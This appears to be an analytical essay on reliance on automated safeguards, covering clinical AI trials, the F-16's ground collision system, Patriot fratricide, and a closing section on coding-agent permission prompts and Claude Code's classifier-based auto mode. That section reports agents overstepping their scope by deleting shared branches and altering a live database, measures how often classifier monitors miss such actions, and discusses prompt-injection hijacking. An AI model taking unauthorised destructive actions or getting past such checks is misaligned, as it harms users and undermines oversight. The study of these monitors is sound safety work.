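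The tool's effect on errors grew as well. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3 percent fewer treatment errors and 6.4 percent fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without it, but both differences could have been due to chance. In the following weeks, the reductions were 12.7 and 16.0 percent. The model was still GPT-4o, so this is good evidence that a tool can prevent more errors without becoming more capable.

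It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from coaching, because Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable and didn't randomly assign the coaching. Not every kind of error followed the pattern. The reduction in errors about which tests to order shrank from 13.8 percent in the first month to 10.3 percent afterwards. Coaching seems to have had little lasting effect on the least engaged clinicians, whose left-in-red rates worsened again towards the end.

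Some of the fall in the rate may reflect better paperwork. The tool checks only what clinicians write, so they can sometimes clear a red signal by recording something they had already done. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. But the signals partly reflected quality. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35 percent that ended with yellow and 21 percent that ended with green.

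### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025, although the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main results, which cover the period after the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The analysis was intention-to-treat, so it includes visits in which clinicians ignored the tool.

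These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 percent of visits, and diagnostic errors from about 35 to 29 percent. Such high rates suggest that the physicians applied a strict standard. They also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, and agreement between two physicians rating the same visit was only fair. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

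Patients didn't clearly benefit from the tool. When Penda's staff phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the group without it. Chance could easily explain this difference, and about 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9 versus 12.3 percent), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

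Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared to 13.0 without it. The difference was largest when the tool checked the record many times.

Two patients died in cases where the tool's advice might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the shadow-mode group and couldn't see several red alerts calling for closer examination. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels. The infant's clinician had the tool, which recommended oxygen, but this was early in the first month, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

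### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They followed patients more closely than the previous study did, losing track of only about 1 percent.

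The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds to an 8 percent increase.

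The physicians rated the clinicians' work more highly when the clinicians had the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan as without it. More specific measures didn't clearly improve, including correct antibiotic use for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. The tool may have improved the written record more than the care itself, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

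The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92 percent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The physicians judged 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified.

Full adherence is hard to meet as a standard, because one alert can contain several recommendations. In an example OpenAI published, the tool flagged signs of anaemia, which the clinician had left out of the diagnosis. It recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering more tests and including anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. A reviewer might count this as partial adherence, although the change corrected the main mistake.

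### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The tool looks slightly harmful in the raw figures but helpful in the adjusted ones, which can happen when the two groups contain different mixes of patients. The trial randomly assigned clinical officers rather than patients, and the groups ended up unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585.

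In an invented example, one clinic treats sicker patients than another, and the tool reduces failures at both:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The overall failure rate is higher with the tool only because most of the patients seen with it went to the clinic where failures were more common. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem, and the trial's adjustment does something similar.

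The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is not strong evidence of a benefit. The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, so the apparent benefit depends entirely on the adjustment. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the adjusted estimate, a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures. It said that the decrease was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the raw count was higher with the tool.

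### Too little use, too few failures or too little effect?

The trial may have shown no clear benefit because clinicians didn't follow the advice enough. It added no incentives or enforcement to promote use, because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to measure the tool's effect in routine care. The earlier study suggests that clinicians heed more warnings when they get coaching and feedback. But even with coaching, that study found no clear benefit for patients, although its follow-up was poor.

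The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended and included the same clinics. If some officers in the new control group had used AI Consult before, they may have kept what they learned. Korom and colleagues saw signs of such learning among clinicians with the tool, whose share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45 to 35 percent. Officers in the two groups could also exchange ideas at work.

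The trial had too few failures to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall from 2 to 1 percent, which would mean preventing half of all failures. The 2025 results give little reason to expect an effect that large. If treatment errors caused every failure, and the tool prevented 13 percent of those errors regardless of severity, failures would fall from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent. Detecting that would take well over 100,000 patients under the trial's statistical assumptions. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

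Increasing use of the tool would probably not have been enough for the trial to detect a drop in failures. If coaching had doubled the reduction in treatment errors to 26 percent, failures would have fallen to about 1.5 percent, and detecting that would still have required more than 30,000 patients. The tool could reduce failures further if the errors it catches are unusually dangerous.

The third possibility is that better decisions make little difference to most of these patients. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. The 2025 figures support this. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 4 percent of the patients whom staff reached were still unwell a week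 later. Most of the errors can't have had much effect on recovery in that time, though some, such as a missed diagnosis of high blood pressure, could do harm later.

We can't tell from the trial how much of the missing benefit is due to ignored advice and how much to illnesses that would have passed anyway. The results do suggest the benefit needn't be large to justify the cost. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with the tool. These figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the software, and of any coaching needed to get clinicians to heed it.

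## What happened to protective and advisory systems in the military?

A fighter pilot who has blacked out cannot respond to a warning, so the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) acts without the pilot. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can still switch the system off, and its designers planned for that possibility.

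Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it. Pilots may lose their sense of which way is up, or faint when a hard turn drains blood from the brain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to such crashes.

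The Air Force had tried warnings first. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2005–06 Defense Department analysis which found that the rate of crashes into the ground had not changed despite many ground-warning systems. Some pilots turned the systems off because of nuisance warnings, and others misread a warning or flew the wrong manoeuvre. A pilot who faints is incapacitated for about 28 seconds, according to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025). An aircraft flying at 600 miles per hour covers almost five miles in that time.

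### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Auto-GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout a flight:

1. The navigation system works out where the aircraft is on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. The software predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to pull up now.
3. It uses the map to build a profile of the ground ahead.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile.
5. If the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

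The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, explains why avoiding the ground, the system's purpose, comes last. The software shuts itself off if it can't confirm that the orientation sensors are right, because a mistaken recovery could fly the aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing unless a collision is imminent, because pilots turn off systems that keep interfering.

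This ranking gives up some protection. The system won't save a pilot who faints while the sensor data are unreliable. Waiting until the last moment also leaves little room for error if the map is wrong or the aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted.

The designers could accept these losses because they believed the system would still have prevented up to 98 percent of past crashes. When a system is already this good, a small loss of use outweighs any possible gain in performance. Suppose a more cautious version could prevent 99.5 percent of crashes but interrupted pilots more often. Assuming the danger was spread evenly across flying time, it would prevent fewer crashes than the existing version if pilots switched it off for just 2 percent of that time.

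### A budget of 1.5 seconds

To keep the system from interfering, the designers had to find out when a pull-up would annoy a pilot. In a flight-test programme that began in 1997, test pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

These tests led to a limit that the system should activate no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground, because pilots would regard anything earlier as a nuisance. The engineers called this interval the nuisance budget, and every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery had to fit inside it. At 600 miles per hour, an aircraft travels about 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds.

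Earlier designers defined nuisance by height above the ground. Time is a better measure because an F-16 diving steeply at 3,000 feet may be in more danger than one flying level at 500 feet.

The pull-up also has to be hard. A gentle one would have to begin earlier, when the pilot could still see plenty of room. In Altunkaya and Özkol's mathematical version of these two conditions, the smallest distance between the aircraft and the ground during the recovery must equal a chosen safety buffer, and at least one control must be at its permitted limit until the aircraft reaches that closest point. The system acted too early or too gently if the smallest distance is greater than the buffer, and too late if it is less.

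### Winning over the pilots

Work on Auto-GCAS began in 1984, but F-16 squadrons didn't start using it until 2014. Some of the resistance had little to do with how well it worked. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system and learned that some people in the Air Force believed crashes into the ground "weed out the weak", so good pilots would not need it. Combat equipment also tended to get funding before safety equipment, so supporters promoted Auto-GCAS as both.

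The test pilots expected older colleagues to be the slowest to trust the system. This was a particular problem because many of the people who decided whether to buy it were older pilots. The researchers reported this opinion but did not measure trust by age.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that test pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They became much more accepting of the system once they worried less about false alarms. It also helped that they had seen the system work and that its pull-up resembled the one they had learned in training. Pilots could tell when the system was about to act because two arrows on the cockpit display move toward each other as a collision approaches.

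These interviews support the designers' ranking, but not conclusively, because the pilots had helped develop the system and respected the engineers, and nobody gave a similar group a version that interfered more often.

Evidence from ordinary squadrons is therefore important. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. The pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately, with a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware.

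The study also found that the arrows might change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues had worried about this, because pilots could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can fly. The design relies on pilots flying as they did before they had the system. If they take more risks because they expect the system to save them, it will prevent fewer deaths than its test results suggest.

### How many pilots has it saved?

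By the latest count, Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, head of manufacturer Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its own F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will install it on two types of aircraft.

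Counting an incident as a save means judging what would have happened without the system. Two F-16 pilots fainted over Nevada in separate incidents in 2020. Popular Science reports that both came round during the automatic pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. They would probably have died without the pull-up, but nobody can know whether either would have woken in time.

The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin also disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, whose simpler version of the system uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Safety Center counts all three, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard an alert and recovered without the automatic pull-up.

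Even so, one F-16 save can be better evidence than one success for a hospital warning system. A patient with sepsis may survive without an alert, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive seconds from the ground almost certainly won't survive without help, so we don't need a randomised trial to believe that Auto-GCAS has saved lives.

Comparing crash rates would still help to show how much the system reduces deaths overall. Unlike a count of saves, a crash rate would reflect crashes the system failed to prevent, crashes that happened while it was off, and any extra risks that pilots took because they had it. According to the FAA VAIL Project, F-16s had no crashes of this kind in the eight years or more after the system was installed. If they would otherwise have had one every two years, the chance of going eight years without any would be about 2 percent. That makes luck an unlikely explanation,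 though changes in training or in the amount of flying could have contributed.

Comparing F-16s with and without the system would be more informative, as long as they flew similar missions. The Safety Center told Popular Science in about 2022 that roughly two thirds of F-16s had it. If crashes were spread evenly across the fleet, a system that prevents 98 percent of crashes in the aircraft that have it would prevent only about 65 percent across the whole fleet, even if no pilot ever switched it off. Installing it on the remaining aircraft would prevent far more crashes than improving the software.

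Altunkaya and Özkol cite a projection that the system would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the rest of the F-16's service life. It has already saved more than nine pilots. The projection may have been too low, but generous counting or riskier flying could also have raised the total.

### A similar score with far more interruptions

NASA has designed a version of the system for small civilian aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) reports that this version prevented 98.5 percent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, about the same as the figure for the F-16.

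The evaluators then ran the software on recorded position data from more than 8,000 real flights to see when it would have taken control. It would have done so unnecessarily on over 30 percent of them, especially around airports. Airports are difficult for the software because a landing aircraft is supposed to get close to the ground.

A pilot who made 100 similar flights a year could expect unneeded interventions on at least 30 of them. If pilots responded by switching the system off for 40 percent of their flying, it would prevent about 59 percent of collisions. A system that prevented 80 percent of collisions in tests would protect more people if pilots left it on.

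No pilots took part in the replay, so we don't know how many would switch the system off. The evaluators concluded that this version needed more tuning, and further work may fix the problem. Switching the software off automatically near airports would prevent many interruptions, but pilots would lose its protection during landings.

A fighter has enough power to climb out of most trouble, so Auto-GCAS needs only one manoeuvre. A small, slower aeroplane is harder to protect in this respect because it may have to turn left or right instead, which means the software must check at least three escape routes.

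Good protection doesn't always require frequent interruptions. Altunkaya and Özkol's own design kept a simulated F-16 from hitting the ground in 849 of 850 dives without activating too early. However, these results come only from simulation, and tests that begin in a dive can't show how the system would behave during thousands of ordinary landings.

### When operators trusted Patriot too much

Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them automatically or with an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft.

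The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as a missile designed to attack radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not taught them enough about false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

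The crew's trust in the software was only part of the problem. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly, was not working, and the Patriot crew lacked good communications with other units. Better equipment might have prevented the deaths even if the crew had trusted the software just as much.

In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed the Patriot missile defense system's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

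With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate could be dangerous. Suppose the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so almost a third would be false. A crew that fired at every alarm would stop the nine missiles it could hit, but it would also attack about four friendly aircraft.

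Patriot crews acted on their system's recommendations, so by response rate alone they did better than most of the doctors and judges described above. But a false alarm can do more harm in a Patriot battery than in an F-16, where an unneeded pull-up causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing. An unneeded missile launch can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Slowing crews down is also dangerous, because an enemy missile they don't intercept in time can kill many people on the ground.

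### Soldiers who asked for different software

Soldiers have also rejected an official system and asked for another. The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) was meant to combine intelligence from many sources so that analysts could, for example, trace a network of people planting roadside bombs. In 2010 Michael Flynn, then the senior US intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent the Pentagon an urgent request for better analysis software. Several units asked for a commercial product from the company Palantir, which many analysts found easier to use.

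DCGS-A could draw on a very wide range of data, but this was of limited use to analysts who struggled to operate the system. Army testers also reported serious reliability problems in 2012. After a legal dispute over whether the Army had properly considered commercial products, it chose Palantir in 2019 to supply part of the system's replacement.

The official system often failed, so for analysts it was not the stronger of the two, and Palantir's product may have been better at the tasks soldiers most needed. Soldiers' requests for Palantir's product are good evidence that the official system wasn't meeting their needs, but they don't show how many attacks either product helped to prevent, since nobody randomly assigned units to one or the other.

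### Who relies on AI advice?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested reliance on advice more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human or an AI system.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected whether they changed their answers.

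An army that gives its staff a short introduction to AI might therefore lead some people who ignore the advice to follow it too readily. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it can't show what training would do. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake, and a trained Patriot operator might behave differently.

### Accounts opened and decisions changed

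In May 2025, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, an AI tool that helps staff analyse intelligence and identify targets, had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon site that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025. By February 2026, the Pentagon reported that the site had more than a million users, out of the roughly three million people it was meant to serve.

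These adoption figures are impressive, but they combine very different kinds of use. Someone who tried a chatbot once to shorten an email counts the same as an analyst who consults it every day. The totals can also change for reasons unrelated to usefulness, such as orders from commanders or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits.

Even daily use doesn't show that a tool affects decisions. A targeting officer might open Maven each morning, read its recommendations and choose the same targets as before. That officer would appear as an active user, and so would one who accepted every recommendation without checking it and may have relied on the software too much.

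## Do people check what coding agents ask to do?

Coding agents can record every time a user approves or rejects an action, so their makers can measure more than how many people use them.

A coding agent is an AI program that does software tasks by reading files, writing code and running commands on a computer. Some commands do damage that doesn't appear in the finished code. Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which it published in March 2026, lists incidents inside the company. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate versions of a project's code) from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

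The usual safeguard is a permission prompt. The agent stops before a risky step, shows the command and waits for the user to approve it. Claude Code originally required approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The prompts let users, who usually know the project and the agent's task, block any risky step, but they protect only users who read them, and users can also turn them off.

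### How users answer the prompts

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Almost half of command-line users have written their own rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly the same as allowing anything.

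The approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If three in 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.7 percent of all requests. Most requests are probably harmless. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that an automatic checker blocked something in only about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto. A session can include dozens of requests.

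Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, so they don't approve everything by reflex. However, a user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better, and there is seldom a similar reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. The difference between 3 and 39 percent could mean that people click through commands without reading them, or that they save their attention for decisions where their opinion matters.

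*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests from coding agents. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, similar to alert fatigue in doctors. But 77 percent said they check more closely when an agent asks to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

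Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful about the actions they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't, 70 percent against 43 percent. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests.

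### Planting a dangerous command

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

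People also added little to auto mode's automatic check. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent.

Developers may do better on their own projects, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82 percent said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is sensible. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

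The decline over a session is also uncertain. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command would appear. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

People caught much more in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of these seven. A developer who has clicked through 50 harmless commands is in a very different position from these participants, who saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, more than a third of which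 described an action the user hadn't requested.

Fewer and better-chosen prompts didn't make people more careful in Yan's experiment. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group approved 46 percent of those seven, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every prompt. A third group wrote their own rules in advance. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about.

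Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. More than 80 percent of participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Anthropic's testers had less reason to approve their command, because it was clearly dangerous.

### An automatic check in two stages

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit project files without a check, since developers can usually undo such edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that labels them safe or unsafe.

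The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

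Anthropic's March tests show what the second stage gained and lost:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column covers 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work. The second covers 52 cases in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true share missed by both stages could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

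Anthropic therefore chose the version that misses more but has fewer false blocks. In a long session with a false-block rate of 8.5 percent, an agent would reach the limit of 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, and the prompts would come back. At 0.4 percent, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

Using both stages can also increase protection if it keeps people from turning the check off. The first stage alone catches 93.4 percent of the overeager actions, compared with 83 percent for both stages. But it would stop fewer dangerous actions overall if it led users to switch to bypass mode in more than about 11 percent of the sessions in which they would have kept the two-stage check. Nobody has published a test of how many users would switch, but a quarter of sessions already start in bypass mode, so 11 percent seems plausible.

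Anthropic wrote in March that whether 17 percent is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip all checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. This framing is right, and the August experiment suggests that few people approve every action carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits the experiment if people review only a few important commands, because they will be fresher for each one than someone answering a fiftieth prompt.

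### A rough estimate of total protection

Suppose a quarter of sessions bypass the prompts and people catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in the rest. The prompts would then stop about 10 percent of all dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6). A classifier that catches 89 percent would stop as many if it ran in about 11 percent of sessions.

This estimate combines real Claude Code users' decisions about whether to bypass the prompts with paid testers' answers to them. It also assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in sessions with and without the prompts. Developers may bypass the prompts mainly in isolated environments, where a bad command can do little harm, or mainly for long jobs, where more can go wrong.

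The classifier would still stop more dangerous commands than the prompts under a much more generous assumption about users. If users caught 60 percent of these commands, as in Yan's experiment, the prompts would stop about 45 percent overall. A classifier that catches 83 percent would exceed that if it ran in over 54 percent of sessions.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026, rating how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

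These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and 63 in each group caused serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm.

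Users also chose which mode to work in. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and auto mode will look safer than it is. But auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, which gives it more chances to do damage in each session. The comparison is encouraging but much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product and customers get more out of agents they don't have to watch.

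### When nobody has stated the limits

The classifier does far worse when the user's request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The tasks came from a benchmark that *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced to test auto mode. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits.

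Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. The other two products approved 80 and 93 percent of the out-of-scope actions. In nearly all these cases, the rule the action broke was not in the request or in the information the agent had gathered, so no checker could have known it. The user might have known it, which is an advantage of asking a person who is paying attention. No people took the same test, so we don't know how many would have noticed.

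When Yang and colleagues sent the same 24 actions to Claude Code's checker again, this time using a stronger model, its misses fell from ten to one. But the stronger model had refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, more than half the set. A comparison based only on misses would have favored the stronger model despite these false blocks.

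Stating the limits worked much better. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's checker missed 8 percent of out-of-scope actions, compared with 67 percent in a repeat of the original test. Its rate of false blocks fell from 42 to 2 percent. When the agents themselves had this sentence from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would probably leave things out. Still, taking a few minutes to state limits or read a plan may prevent more harm than approving commands one by one.

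People and classifiers can't judge a command well if its text doesn't show what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command ran a tool that published a project but also overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and then judging a short report of its effects.

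Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the developer Simon Willison agrees that automatic checks are better than constant prompts, but doubts that any checker could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a malicious package before testing the code. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But its latest models resisted more than 99.9 percent of such attempts without auto mode, so this test can't show how much the checker adds.

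### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People who have used Claude Code for longer give it more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of how people used the program up to early 2026. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

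Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, oversight falls less than the rate of manual approval does.

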